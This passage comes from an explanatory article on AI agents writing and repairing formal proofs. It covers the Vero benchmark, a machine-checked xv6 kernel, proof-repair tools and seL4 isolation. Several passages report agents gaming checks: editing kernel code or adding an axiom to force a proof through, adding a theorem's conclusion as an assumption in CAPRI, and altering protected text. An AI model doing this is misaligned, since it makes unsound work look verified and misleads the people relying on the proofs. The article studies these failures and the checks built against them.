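| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

No agent solved ten of the projects in either mode. Some of this work is also smaller than the word "repository" suggests. Some of the original sources run to tens of thousands of lines, but the best agent's median solution had only 65 lines of code, along with more than a thousand lines of proof.

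An agent sometimes proved more when it wrote its own code. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a complicated reference algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove. It then proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 for the reference code. The simpler programs were less efficient, but the specifications did not require efficiency. A control program with a deadline of a few milliseconds would need a specification that also limits running time.

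At very high effort, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications in code-and-proof mode, so its problem was finishing whole projects. In Ye and colleagues' measurements, specifications that mention another module were hardly harder to prove than the rest, although their introduction lists invariants that span several modules among the causes of difficulty. The failure rate was 14.9 percentage points higher for specifications that use one of the project's own helper definitions, and 11.7 points higher for those that call the same function repeatedly. The highest failure rate, 47.1%, was for specifications that require an output to account for all the relevant inputs.

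For the ledger, such a requirement might be that every account in a list of transactions appears in the final statement. Checking the code for a single transaction cannot prove this. The agent has to find a property of the whole ledger, equivalent to a loop invariant, and prove that every operation preserves it. Several specifications usually depend on the same invariant, which would explain why failures came in clusters. The best agent left 16 projects unfinished in code-and-proof mode, and nine still had more than ten unproved specifications.

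Successful agents built up lemmas they could reuse. In 80 of the 82 solved runs, at least one lemma helped to prove two or more specifications, and lemmas made up nearly three quarters of the proof text. Unsuccessful agents more often tried to prove each specification separately. They also settled on their code early and kept working on a stuck proof when changing the code might have made it easier. The time limit explains some of the weaker results, though. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were still writing when time ran out, and they had not begun a proof for most of the specifications they missed.

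To avoid blaming agents for its own mistakes, the team built an audit into the benchmark. An agent that suspects a mistake can submit a formal proof of one of these claims:

- The reference code violates some specification: ¬(S₁(c) ∧ … ∧ Sₙ(c)).
- No program can satisfy a certain specification: ¬∃p S(p).
- Some program satisfies each specification in a group, but none satisfies them all together.

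Suppose the drone's limiter had one specification that its result is always at least 1 and another that the result is 0 for negative commands. Either is easy to satisfy alone, but no limiter satisfies both, and an agent could prove this in a few lines. Lean checks the proof, and a person then corrects the benchmark. While preparing the projects, the team caught several errors this way that their own reviews had missed. The audit can't detect a wrong specification that a program can still satisfy, such as "the result is always 0".

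### A complete operating-system kernel

Vero contains no concurrent programs, in which several activities run at once and may interfere with one another. Concurrency is used throughout xv6, a Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code and includes a file system and device drivers. It runs on several processor cores, whereas the verified version of seL4 runs on one.

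Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify the xv6 kernel in Rocq. Their theorem covers the compiled machine code, 8,725 instructions running on a detailed model of a RISC-V computer, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They proved that if the machine starts with this kernel in memory and a given set of files on its disk, every possible execution preserves the kernel's invariants. User programs therefore cannot corrupt the kernel's memory, and the file system stays consistent even if the power fails during a write.

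A second theorem, built on the first, describes what a person at the console can see. If the user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. This result depends on much of the system, because the shell has to start a new process, the kernel has to load a program from disk into the right part of memory, and interrupts must not disturb any of it. The theorem also covers other simple commands, files that survive a restart, and unverified programs that run in a sandbox. If the user types a command that overwrites the shell, the theorem allows any output but still guarantees the kernel's invariants.

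Concurrency is the difficult part. Suppose a shared counter stands at 5 and two cores each increment it by loading the value, adding 1 and storing the result. If both cores load 5 before either stores its result, both store 6, and one addition is lost. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which only one core can hold at a time. A proof that listed every order in which the cores might take their steps would be too long to be practical.

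Kaashoek and Zeldovich use concurrent separation logic, in which the proof for a piece of code must own a location in memory before the code may read or write it. While the lock is free, it owns the counter. Code that acquires the lock takes ownership of the counter and must give it back when it releases the lock. Two pieces of code can never own the counter at once, so the proof of the addition can ignore the other cores. A general theorem then combines the separate proofs into one about the whole machine.

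The proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in grep, a text-search program that comes with it. It also exposed one in the official RISC-V model and one in the tool that translates this model into Lean. One kernel bug was that xv6 had no code to record which pages of memory programs have used, a job that RISC-V hardware leaves to the kernel by default. Testing had not revealed this because the developers had used only an emulator that does the recording itself. Another kernel bug could make a core run instructions left over from an earlier program, because the kernel did not clear them from the core's cache after loading a new program.

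Like a basic Hoare triple, the theorem only limits what the system may do. It does not guarantee liveness, meaning that something will eventually happen, so a kernel that froze at start-up would satisfy it. (Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to check that it prints something.) On a drone, a kernel could permanently stop running the limiter and still satisfy the theorem. The proof also does not rule out information leaks between processes, and the kernel can still halt when it runs out of certain table entries. The proof assumes that writes to memory become visible to other cores in a more orderly way than RISC-V's basic rules require.

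### What the kernel proof cost

At the rate of the original seL4 proof, proving xv6 would have taken more than eight person-years. The two authors spent less than seven person-months, including the time to build the proof framework, even if they worked on nothing else for 102 days.

The comparison is loose because the two proofs cover different things. The seL4 team proved that every kernel call finishes. The xv6 proof does not show this, but it covers several cores, the disk and much more of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were also unusually well prepared. Kaashoek co-wrote xv6, and both had been publishing work on proved file systems since 2015. A team of ordinary developers would probably need longer.

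They paid less than $3,000 for flat-rate Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of renting some cloud computers. A company paying by the token might pay a very different amount. The models read 174 billion tokens, nearly all repeated text from a cache, which would cost about $17,000 at even ten cents per million. The code and proofs are public, so anyone can check them with Rocq. The figures for effort come from the authors' own logs, which lack about 9% of the sessions.

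The development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated 330,000 of these, and Claude wrote the rest. That is 240 lines for every line of the kernel, compared with about 19 for the original seL4 proof. Proofs about machine instructions are longer than proofs about C, but the authors also encouraged long proofs. Tactics that search for a proof step save people typing but take time to run. An agent can write out every detail instead, and the proof then checks faster. An agent later translated everything into Lean, in about half as many lines. Length in itself is no longer much of an obstacle, since people don't have to write or read these lines and a 24-core machine can rebuild and check the Rocq version in 81 minutes.

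### Where the human effort went

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, totalling 160,000 words, about three times the length of their paper. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and many told an agent to finish a particular proof. In the long ones, Kaashoek and Zeldovich decided how to organise the proof.

The agents were bad at this. At first they described every file system operation by its effect on the raw contents of disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. They succeeded after the researchers made them introduce files, directories and a directory tree as separate concepts. They also needed help deciding which part of the kernel should own each piece of memory at each moment. Once a function had a clear specification and the shared invariants were in place, they could usually prove the function correct. The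 agents in Vero had a similar weakness. They could prove most specifications but often missed the invariants that several specifications shared.

Sometimes an agent kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to its goal. The authors later concluded that in each of these cases they had not fully understood the problem themselves. They discarded the work and wrote a more precise goal. Three parts of the kernel needed three rounds of this. Having other agents criticise a plan before anyone carried it out also helped. One agent had been revising a design for two days without success. Two reviewing agents then went over it with the first about ten times within a few hours, and the first agent completed the proof in about two more hours.

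People also had to watch for shortcuts. An agent trying to prove the correctness of the function that allocates a new file's entry on disk changed the kernel's code on one attempt to make the proof go through, and on another added the missing fact as an axiom. The researchers caught the changed code because the agent had no permission to alter the official version, and an automatic report of all the axioms exposed the other attempt. The proof was impossible because of a bug the agent had not noticed. A different function marked an entry as free before it had finished with it, so another process could take the entry too early.

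Rocq could not have caught the most serious mistake. The agents had proved that the file system survives crashes, but only by assuming that every restart begins with a fresh copy of the original disk. The theorem therefore gave no assurance about files saved before a crash. An agent had noted this problem in a long list of minor details, which the authors had not read to the end. They learned of it only when they asked for all finished projects to be archived and an agent replied that this one was unfinished.

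To know what the final theorem about the console means, a person has to understand the definitions in its statement. These take up 4,627 lines, not counting the official RISC-V model, which is another 21,000. About a third of the 4,627 lines describe what the console may show, and most of the others describe the machine. The definitions are a very small part of the 1.6 million lines, but they are still more than two thirds as long as the kernel.

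## What happens to a proof when the software changes, and how is it repaired?

The theorem about xv6 covers one particular sequence of machine instructions. If someone edits a line of the kernel, or compiles the same source with a newer compiler, the instructions change and the theorem no longer applies. The old proof is still correct, but only for the old version. Someone has to run the proof checker on the new version and change whatever fails until everything checks. Researchers call this proof repair.

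### Why a proof stops checking

There are four common causes, and they need different repairs.

- The code has changed. The old argument may not fit the new program, even if the new program is correct.
- The specification has changed. If the drone's limiter must now return a multiple of 10, its old proof is no longer enough, although nobody has touched the code.
- A library or the prover has changed. A new release may rename a lemma or alter what a tactic does.
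- The solver is unstable. An edit that doesn't affect the meaning of the program can still make an SMT solver run out of time.

Changes to the prover can quickly make a proof generator much less effective. AutoVerus, the 2024 system that writes proofs for Rust programs, originally proved 137 of 150 tasks with GPT-4o. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, ran the same tasks on a newer version of Verus. Four of the tasks no longer verified, and AutoVerus, again with GPT-4o, proved only 39% of the other 146. They attribute the drop to changes in Verus. AutoVerus's handwritten advice about particular error messages goes out of date when those messages change.

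### Two changes to the loop

The program that finds the drone's largest speed reading started at the beginning of the list. Suppose a programmer rewrites it to start at the end:

```
method Largest(v: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires v.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < v.Length ==> v[k] <= m
{
  m := v[v.Length - 1];
  var i := v.Length - 1;
  while i > 0
    invariant 0 <= i < v.Length
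    invariant forall k :: i <= k < v.Length ==> v[k] <= m
  {
    i := i - 1;
    if v[i] > m { m := v[i]; }
  }
}
```

The specification has not changed, and the program still meets it, but the old invariant fails immediately. It required m to be at least as large as every reading before position i. With the readings 9 and 3, the new program begins with m = 3 and i = 1, but the reading before position 1 is 9, which is larger than m.

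The new invariant requires m to be at least as large as every reading from position i to the end. At the start, the only such reading is the last one, and m equals it. Each pass moves i one place to the left and compares m with the reading there, so the invariant stays true. When the loop ends, i is 0, so the invariant covers the whole list. Dafny checks the new invariant just as it checked the old one. Proofs about code that calls Largest rely only on its specification, so the change does not affect them.

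The next change is harder to handle. A second list, ok, marks which readings are valid, and the programmer makes the loop skip the invalid ones. If the readings are 3 and 9 and the 9 is invalid, the new program returns 3. The postcondition fails because it requires m to be at least as large as every reading, including the 9. Searching for a better invariant would not help, since any invariant that passed all three tests would prove this false postcondition.

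What to do depends on why the drone needs the number, and the prover has no information about that. There are several legitimate responses:

- Undo the change. If other code uses m to scale a graph of all the readings, the graph needs the 9 to fit on it.
- Remove the invalid readings before calling Largest. The function and its proof then stay as they were, but the caller has to show that at least one reading is left.
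- Change the specification, with the agreement of whoever is responsible for the requirement.

The obvious new postcondition is that m is at least every valid reading. This is true of the new program, but it is also true of the old one, which returns 9, and 9 is at least 3. A proof of it would not show that the program ignores invalid readings. The specification also needs the half that the earlier example left out, namely that m is itself one of the valid readings:

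```
method LargestValid(v: array<int>, ok: array<bool>) returns (m: int)
  requires v.Length == ok.Length
  requires exists k :: 0 <= k < v.Length && ok[k]
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < v.Length && ok[k] ==> v[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < v.Length && ok[k] && v[k] == m
```

The second "requires" line states that at least one reading must be valid, because otherwise no m could satisfy the last line. The loop also has to change, because the first reading may be invalid and the program has to record whether it has found a valid one yet. The invariant becomes "either no reading so far is valid, or m is the largest valid reading so far". When the loop ends, the new precondition rules out the first possibility.

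A tool whose only job is to remove the error has easier options. It could delete the postcondition, or it could write this one:

```
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < v.Length && ok[k] && v[k] <= m ==> v[k] <= m
```

This line means that every valid reading that is at most m is at most m, which is true of any program, though at a glance it looks like the correct line. Dafny would correctly accept it, and a developer who checked only for errors would think the repair had worked.

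### Failures without a meaningful change

SMT solvers use rules of thumb to decide what to try next, because solving a problem by brute force can take impractically long. The order of the formulas, or even the names of the variables, can affect these decisions. A check that took a second may therefore time out after a variable is renamed.

Mariposa, a tool that Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues published in 2023, measures how much a solver's success depends on the way a query is written. It takes a query that a verification tool has sent to the solver and makes many versions with the same meaning, for example by renaming and reordering. It then records how many versions the solver finishes within a time limit. A query is stable if nearly all versions succeed, unsolvable if nearly all fail, and unstable if the result depends on the version.

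Verus does well on this test. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports no unstable queries among 363 in IronKV, a key-value store, and 5 among 1,472 in Splinter, a storage system. Even a few can cause trouble, because a project passes verification only if every query succeeds. If each of five unstable queries independently fails in one version out of ten, an edit that alters all five has a 41% chance of making verification fail.

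A success rate depends on the time limit. A query whose versions take between one second and ten minutes looks perfectly stable if the limit is twenty minutes. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, therefore use the coefficient of variation,

CV = σ / μ,

where μ is the mean running time over all versions and σ is the standard deviation. They call a query unstable if its CV is at least 1 with 95% confidence, and fall back on success rates where some versions time out. They ran 60,000 reordered queries through two widely used solvers, Z3 and cvc5. Among randomly chosen queries, between 0 and 9% were unstable, depending on the solver and on where the queries came from. For one group of hard queries, on which at least one solver had originally timed out, the figure for Z3 was 29%. These queries came from bug-finding tools and a solver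 competition, so the percentages may not carry over to Dafny or Verus. But slower queries also tended to vary more, which is bad news for large proofs.

In some cases the original query took nearly sixteen minutes and a reordered version took almost no time. All versions have the same meaning, so a proof of one holds for all of them. A tool can therefore try several orders and keep whichever works, though the next edit may bring the problem back.

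### Repair by rule

Before researchers used language models for this, they tried to compute repairs from the change. PUMPKIN PATCH, a tool for Rocq that Ringer, Yazdani and colleagues described in *Adapting Proof Automation to Adapt Proofs* (2018), learns from a repair that a person has made. Suppose a dozen proofs use a lemma about the limiter that guarantees r ≤ max + 1, and someone changes the lemma to guarantee r ≤ max. Those proofs may now fail, even though the new fact is stronger, because they were written for the old formula.

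An engineer repairs one of the twelve broken proofs by adding a step that derives r ≤ max + 1 from r ≤ max. Rocq stores every proof as a term, a kind of program, so PUMPKIN PATCH can compare the proof before and after the repair. It uses the difference to extract a general function that turns any proof of r ≤ max into a proof of r ≤ max + 1. The engineer can use that function in the other eleven proofs. This works only if someone has already made one repair and the other proofs have the same gap. If the new lemma were weaker than the old one, no such function would exist.

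A later tool, Pumpkin Pi, repairs proofs when a programmer replaces a data type with an equivalent one (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2020, *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences*). Two types A and B are equivalent if there are functions f from A to B and g from B to A such that g(f(a)) = a and f(g(b)) = b for all values. Suppose the drone's software first marked readings with a type that has two values, Valid and Invalid, and a programmer replaces it with a type that wraps true or false. These types are equivalent in two ways, since "true" could stand for either mark, so the engineer has to tell the tool which one is meant. Pumpkin Pi then replaces every operation in the old proofs that builds or takes apart a value of the old type with its counterpart for the new one.

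Changing how numbers are represented is a harder example. Proof assistants often define a natural number as either 0 or the successor of another natural number, so 3 is the successor of the successor of the successor of 0. This definition suits induction, which proves a claim for 0 and then for n + 1, assuming it holds for n. But computing with it is very slow, and a programmer may want to switch to binary numbers, which are built from digits. To transfer the proofs, Pumpkin Pi needs a binary zero, a function that adds 1 to a binary number, and a rule that allows induction over binary numbers in steps of 1. The transferred proofs then keep the structure of the old ones.

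The method handles only changes that fit an equivalence, but these include some that add information. If a programmer replaces lists with lists of a fixed length, for instance, someone has to prove that each list has the stated length. Pumpkin Pi separates out that proof and automates the rest. *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (2023) extends the method to types in which several representations stand for the same value, as 1/2 and 2/4 do. None of this would help with the change to skip invalid readings, because that change alters the program's answers and the old proof contains no argument for the new ones.

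### Repair from error messages and counterexamples

Language models can attempt any kind of repair. *Baldur* (First, Rabe and colleagues, 2023) trained one to fix its own failed proofs in Isabelle. To create the training examples, the team had an earlier model attempt every theorem in the training set, then paired each failed proof and its error message with the human-written proof. In one case, the model tried induction over a set, and Isabelle returned an error because it could not determine which induction rule to use. The set could have been infinite, so a correct proof had to cover that case too.

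Baldur proved 47.9% of 6,336 theorems without repair. Repair added 1.5 percentage points, or about 95 theorems, compared with using the same computing time for fresh attempts, and the gain depended on including the error message. The gain was small even in 2023, but feeding errors back to the model has since become standard.

An error message often doesn't show what is wrong. Suppose a model proposes the invariant "once i reaches n, m is at least every reading" for the original loop, which starts at the beginning of the list. The invariant holds at the start, is true in every run of the program and implies the postcondition, but the verifier reports that it may fail at the end of a pass. A counterexample shows why. Suppose the readings are 9 and 3, with i = 1 and m = 0. The invariant holds because i has not reached n. After one more pass, i is 2 and m is 3, so the invariant is false because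 m is less than 9. No real run reaches the state before that pass, since m would already be 9. The invariant is too weak because it allows this state, and the repair is to rule out states in which m is smaller than a reading already seen.

The solver behind Verus could in principle supply such states. But for a similar program that finds a maximum, Verus produced a 7,083-line query, and the solver returned "unknown" with a 3,130-line log describing a list of 1,681 numbers, most of them without values. ExVerus avoids this by having a language model write a much smaller query about the program's own variables. For the same program, the result was a list of two numbers, both −1, with i = 1 and a supposed maximum of 0.

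ExVerus repairs a proof as follows.

1. A model writes a first proof, and Verus reports an error.
2. The model writes a short script that asks Z3 for values that trigger the error. To keep the problem easy, it may fix some details, for example by assuming that the list has two elements. By default it looks for ten counterexamples.
3. If the error concerns an invariant, ExVerus checks each counterexample. It copies the loop body into a separate function, sets the variables to the counterexample's values, and has Verus check the invariants before and after one pass. For an invariant that fails at the end of a pass, the check before the pass has to succeed and the one after it has to fail.
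4. The model judges whether a real run could reach these states. If so, the invariant is false and needs replacing. If not, it needs strengthening.
5. The model writes several new versions of the proof. ExVerus ranks them by how many counterexamples they rule out and returns to step 2 with the best one, for up to ten rounds.

Yang, Sun and colleagues compared ExVerus with AutoVerus and with a simple loop that returns Verus's error messages to the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the results were:

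| Source of tasks | Error messages only | AutoVerus | ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBench (146 tasks) | 83.6% | 75.3% | 88.4% |
| DafnyBench (67) | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| LeetCode (28) | 25.0% | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| HumanEval (68) | 29.4% | 27.9% | 41.2% |

The paper mainly compares ExVerus with AutoVerus, which was at a disadvantage on the newer Verus, so the simple loop is the fairer baseline. ExVerus proved seven more tasks than the loop on VerusBench, one more on LeetCode and eight more on HumanEval, but no more on DafnyBench. Weaker models often gained more. With DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, the share of VerusBench tasks proved rose from 60.3% to 71.9%.

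The counterexamples seem to identify good repairs. In a separate test, the team took 187 proofs that each needed a change to exactly one invariant, and allowed one round of repair. Verus accepted 64% of the candidates that ruled out at least one counterexample, compared with 39% of those that ruled out none. Using ten counterexamples instead of one raised the number of repaired proofs only from 100 to 106.

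Counterexamples also helped with one much larger proof, in a 4,179-line file, about a controller that manages copies of programs in a computing cluster. A coding agent had failed twice with the same instructions, concluding the first time that the available axioms were not sufficient. When the team told the agent to write out a concrete counterexample first, it found the missing step and finished the proof. The team picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the method works at this scale.

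Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, trained TopoVerus, a 32-billion-parameter model, to write a counterexample, a short diagnosis and a repaired proof, in that order, in a single response. Nothing checks the counterexample itself. During training, the model earns a reward if Verus accepts the final proof, but none if it has altered the program or its specification, so it learns to write counterexamples that lead to successful repairs.

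Another reward concerns the order of the invariants. One of the team's examples is a binary search, which looks for a target in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range between two positions, low and high. The proof needs invariants that keep low and high inside the list, and one stating that everything to the right of high is larger than the target. A faulty version of that last invariant also included position high. The model produced a counterexample that contradicted its own values when the range invariants were missing, but found a useful one once they were present. For the list 1, 3, 5 and the target 5, with low and high both at the last position, the faulty invariant would require 5 to be greater than 5. Changing one ≤ to < repairs it.

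The team therefore worked out in advance which invariants in each training program depend on which others. The extra reward is

(share of the needed invariants that the model wrote) × (share of dependent pairs that it wrote in the right order).

TopoVerus solved 61.6% of 471 problems on the first attempt, 5.7 points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model it was compared with. In the team's ablations, using counterexamples instead of ordinary written reasoning added 11.2 points, and the reward for order added 7.9. More than half of the problems (266) are disguised versions of VerusBench programs, so the average reflects performance on small exercises more than on systems code.

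Feedback can also help decide when to stop repairing a proof. Tan's (2026) MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes a system for Lean that splits a hard goal into smaller ones and works on each separately. A component called the proof reviser uses the errors and history of an attempt to decide whether to continue, split the goal differently or give up on that line of proof. On a pilot set of 26 tasks, the full system solved 18 (69.2%), while the same model with five rounds of direct repair solved 12 (46.2%).

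Little of that improvement is due to the reviser. The best version without it solved 17 tasks for about $44, compared with $133 for the version with it. The version without the reviser also had search tools that the other lacked, so the one-task difference is hard to interpret. The 26 tasks were ones that an earlier run had failed to solve, not a random sample. On 30 tasks from the verification of a real cryptographic library, direct repair solved three and direct repair with tools solved five. The full system solved two, in a run that Tan describes as partial.

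### Keeping the theorem fixed

False repairs like the one to the drone's postcondition also happen in practice. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) asked an AI model to repair an Isabelle proof about renaming events in a formal model. On one attempt, the AI model added the theorem's conclusion to its assumptions. This made the proof trivial, and Isabelle accepted it.

Isabelle checks only the file it receives. It has no record of what the theorem used to be or which parts the developer wanted to keep. CAPRI therefore adds a second check. For each task, the developer writes a short file, C, that marks the region the model may edit and lists forbidden commands, such as the one that admits a theorem without proof. If R is the original project and R′ is the model's version, the rule is

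Accept(R, R′, C) = Build(R′) ∧ Conforms(R, R′, C).

The new version builds if Isabelle accepts it. It conforms if every byte outside the marked region is unchanged, the theorem is still there, and no forbidden command appears. The conformance check deliberately rejects even a harmless extra space outside the region, because an exact rule is easier to verify than a judgement about which changes are harmless.

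The team tested five repair workflows on twelve broken proofs, three times each, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Isabelle accepted the result in 144 of the 180 runs, but in six of those the model had changed protected text. It had added the assumption in one run and deleted material around the proof in the other five. All six came from workflows that let the model edit the whole file and try again after an error. One of these workflows produced a valid repair in 31 of 36 runs and an unauthorised one in three. When the model could return only the text of the proof, 29 of 36 runs succeeded and none changed protected text.

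That protection seems worth losing two repairs out of 36. The restriction works for the drone's reversed loop, where only the code and the invariant change, but not for the loop that skips invalid readings, because its specification has to change. For that loop, a developer would first have to write and approve the new specification, and could then lock it before asking a model for the proof. The check also doesn't show whether the original specification was any good.

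### Old proofs and real changes

In most of these experiments, a model repairs a failed proof it has just written for a small program with a fixed specification. In maintenance, the proof used to work, someone else often wrote it, and the change that broke it may affect hundreds of other proofs. Success in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that a model can maintain proofs.

CAPRI's results hint that real failures are harder to repair than deliberately deleted proofs. Six of its twelve tasks were real failures from the history of the team's own projects, and the team created the other six by deleting a working proof. The three workflows that allowed several attempts each repaired the deleted proofs in all 18 runs. On the real failures, they succeeded in 13, 11 and 14 of 18 runs, and one of the six was never repaired by any workflow. The sample is very small, and the real failures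 may simply have involved harder theorems.

*APE-Bench* (Xin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from the history of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The current version has 100 tasks from 67 changes that contributors made in one week of January 2026. For each task, the agent gets the library as it was just before the change and a plain-language instruction. One task is to shorten the proof that the square root is continuous and add three facts about how square roots grow. Lean has to accept the result, and a panel of three language models then judges whether the agent followed the instruction without making unnecessary changes.

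With a budget of $3 per task, Gemini 3 Flash completed 47% of the tasks, GPT-5.2 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 24%. The same models proved between 92% and 100% of the Mathlib theorems in an older benchmark that only requires proofs. Gemini 3 Flash did best mainly because it is cheap and could make more attempts within the budget. Newer models would probably do better, but making a requested change to a library is much harder than proving a given theorem.

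The judges are not fully reliable either. They agreed with human experts on 58 of 64 solutions. In one disagreement, the task was to add a single fact about an algebraic structure. All three judges accepted the agent's solution, even though it also deleted 15 existing lemmas and renamed six others, which would break any proof elsewhere that used them.

APE-Bench covers mathematics, so its tasks don't involve updating proofs after a program changes. Many of them add or tidy material in a library that already checks, rather than repair broken proofs. Each task also covers a single file, although a change to a widely used definition can break proofs in many files. None of these experiments replays years of code changes to a verified program such as seL4 and measures how much work it takes to make the proofs check again after each one. There is therefore little evidence that models can maintain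 proofs of real software, even though they have become good at writing them.

If proofs are cheap to generate, some may not need to be repaired. Yao's ten-call runs cost about 15 cents per task, and at that price a developer could discard a small function's proof after every edit and have a model write a new one. This is harder when proofs depend on one another, as they do in seL4. If a new feature makes one of the kernel's shared invariants false, someone has to find a replacement that works for the whole kernel before any of the individual proofs can succeed.

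## How do proofs about parts become a claim about the whole machine?

A drone contains far more software than a kernel like seL4, so engineers try to prove each part correct separately, with each proof relying on the others only through short statements about what passes between the parts.

These statements are called contracts. Each has an assumption A about the component's surroundings and a guarantee G about its behaviour. The component meets the contract if G holds whenever A does. The limiter's Hoare triple has this form, with max ≥ 0 as the assumption and 0 ≤ r ≤ max as the guarantee. Drawing conclusions about a system from its parts' contracts is called assume-guarantee reasoning.

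### A rule for two components

Suppose one component has the contract (A₁, G₁) and sends its output to another with the contract (A₂, G₂). To show that the pair guarantees G under the assumption A, an engineer has to prove that

- A implies A₁,
- A and G₁ together imply A₂, and
- A, G₁ and G₂ together imply G.

None of these formulas refers to code, so a programmer can rewrite either component and the rest of the argument still holds, as long as the new version meets the old contract.

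The rule has two side conditions. The receiving component must get exactly what the other one sends, and the assumptions must not depend on each other in a circle. If they do, both components can meet their contracts while their values stay out of range. For example, suppose the drone's flight controller, the software that turns a speed into motor power, sends the limiter a new value of max on every cycle. The limiter guarantees a command of at most 2,000 if max is at most 2,000. The controller guarantees that the next max is at most 2,000 if the command is. If max starts at 5,000, the limiter may send 3,000. The controller's assumption is then false, so the controller may send 5,000 again, and this can repeat indefinitely.

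The circular reasoning is valid if max starts at no more than 2,000 and each guarantee depends only on values from earlier in the exchange. The first max is then in range, which keeps the first command in range, which keeps the next max in range, and so on. This is the same induction used to prove a loop invariant. If each value depended on the other at the same instant, the induction could not start.

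A tool called AGREE automates such checks for models of whole systems. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) describes how AGREE checks that each component's guarantees satisfy the assumptions of the components downstream, and that the components' guarantees together imply the system's guarantees. AGREE uses SMT solvers to search for a sequence of steps that violates one of these conditions.

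### Composing the drone

The flight controller works for speeds between 0 and 20 metres per second, which is 2,000 in the limiter's centimetres per second. If r is the value that the limiter writes and s is the value that the controller reads, the contracts are:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | nothing | nothing |
| Limiter | max ≥ 0 | 0 ≤ r ≤ max |
| Flight controller | 0 ≤ s ≤ 2,000 | the motors stay within their rated power |

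The claim about the whole machine is that the motors stay within their rated power whatever the planner does. The planner needs no proof, so the remaining task is to derive 0 ≤ s ≤ 2,000 from 0 ≤ r ≤ max.

The limiter alone doesn't ensure that the controller's assumption holds. If max is 2,500, a command of 2,300 passes through the limiter and violates that assumption. The drone therefore needs the condition 0 ≤ max ≤ 2,000. If max is fixed when the software is built, a tool can check this once. If an operator can change max by radio, the component that receives the new value has to guarantee that it stays within this range.

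The units have to match too. Suppose the planner sends speeds in centimetres per second, but the controller reads them as metres per second, and someone sets max to 20 to satisfy the controller. All the inequalities hold, but when the planner sends 20, the drone flies at 20 metres per second instead of 20 centimetres per second.

The derivation also needs s = r. The planner's software includes a camera driver and a large library for running the neural network. If that software shares memory with the controller, a stray write could put 9,000 where the controller reads its input. The limiter's proof would still be correct, but the controller would be acting on a value that didn't come from the limiter. So the claim holds only if max is at most 2,000 and nothing except the limiter can write to the controller's input.

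Cofer and colleagues built a surveillance drone with a similar structure. Its mission planner is old, unverified software, and a filter lets only well-formed flight plans through. Their assurance case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably secure, has a separate goal stating that no path in the model bypasses the filter.

### What seL4's isolation covers

seL4 can supply the missing condition. A program on seL4 can use a piece of memory only if it holds a capability for it, a token that the kernel manages and programs cannot forge. The integrity theorem, as microkerneldude's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* (2021) explains, establishes that a program cannot write to memory without a write capability, and that the kernel will not do so on the program's behalf. An engineer can therefore run the planner, limiter and controller as separate programs and give only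 the limiter a write capability for the controller's input. No instruction in the planner, whether mistaken or malicious, can then change s. The theorem doesn't show that the engineer handed out the right capabilities.

It also doesn't cover every version of seL4. The table combines the list in the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements in its *seL4 News*. The last column comes from Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. Confidentiality means that a program cannot obtain information without authorisation.

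| Processor | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | proved | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| 64-bit Arm | proved | proved | proved | not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| 64-bit x86 | proved | not listed | not listed | not listed |

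These proofs apply to particular boards and settings, and to a single processor core. In hypervisor mode, seL4 can run a complete operating system such as Linux inside a virtual machine, and Cofer and colleagues put their mission planner in one. They describe the kernel on that drone's board as fully verified, but the Foundation lists only the proof of its C code, not the proof of integrity. The team also added a secure gateway to the avionics of a military helicopter, and they acknowledge that nobody had updated the proofs for its hardware.

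The 64-bit Arm result, completed in 2026, matters for drones like the one in the example because a neural network usually needs floating-point arithmetic and often runs under Linux. This is the only configuration in the table that supports both and has security proofs. Barry (2026) notes that supporting them required new proof techniques, because the processor registers they use can keep their contents when the kernel switches from one program to another.

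The camera could also bypass the isolation. Many devices write images to memory without going through the processor. Special hardware can restrict where they write, but none of the verified configurations takes that hardware into account. A wrongly programmed camera could therefore overwrite s without violating the theorem, and an engineer has to rule this out by other means.

The proofs also leave out some of the kernel's own code. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, people review the start-up code, handwritten assembly code and cache handling manually. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a possible crash in cache handling on 32-bit Arm. Its *seL4 Proofs* reports no violation of the specification since 2009 in the code that the proofs cover.

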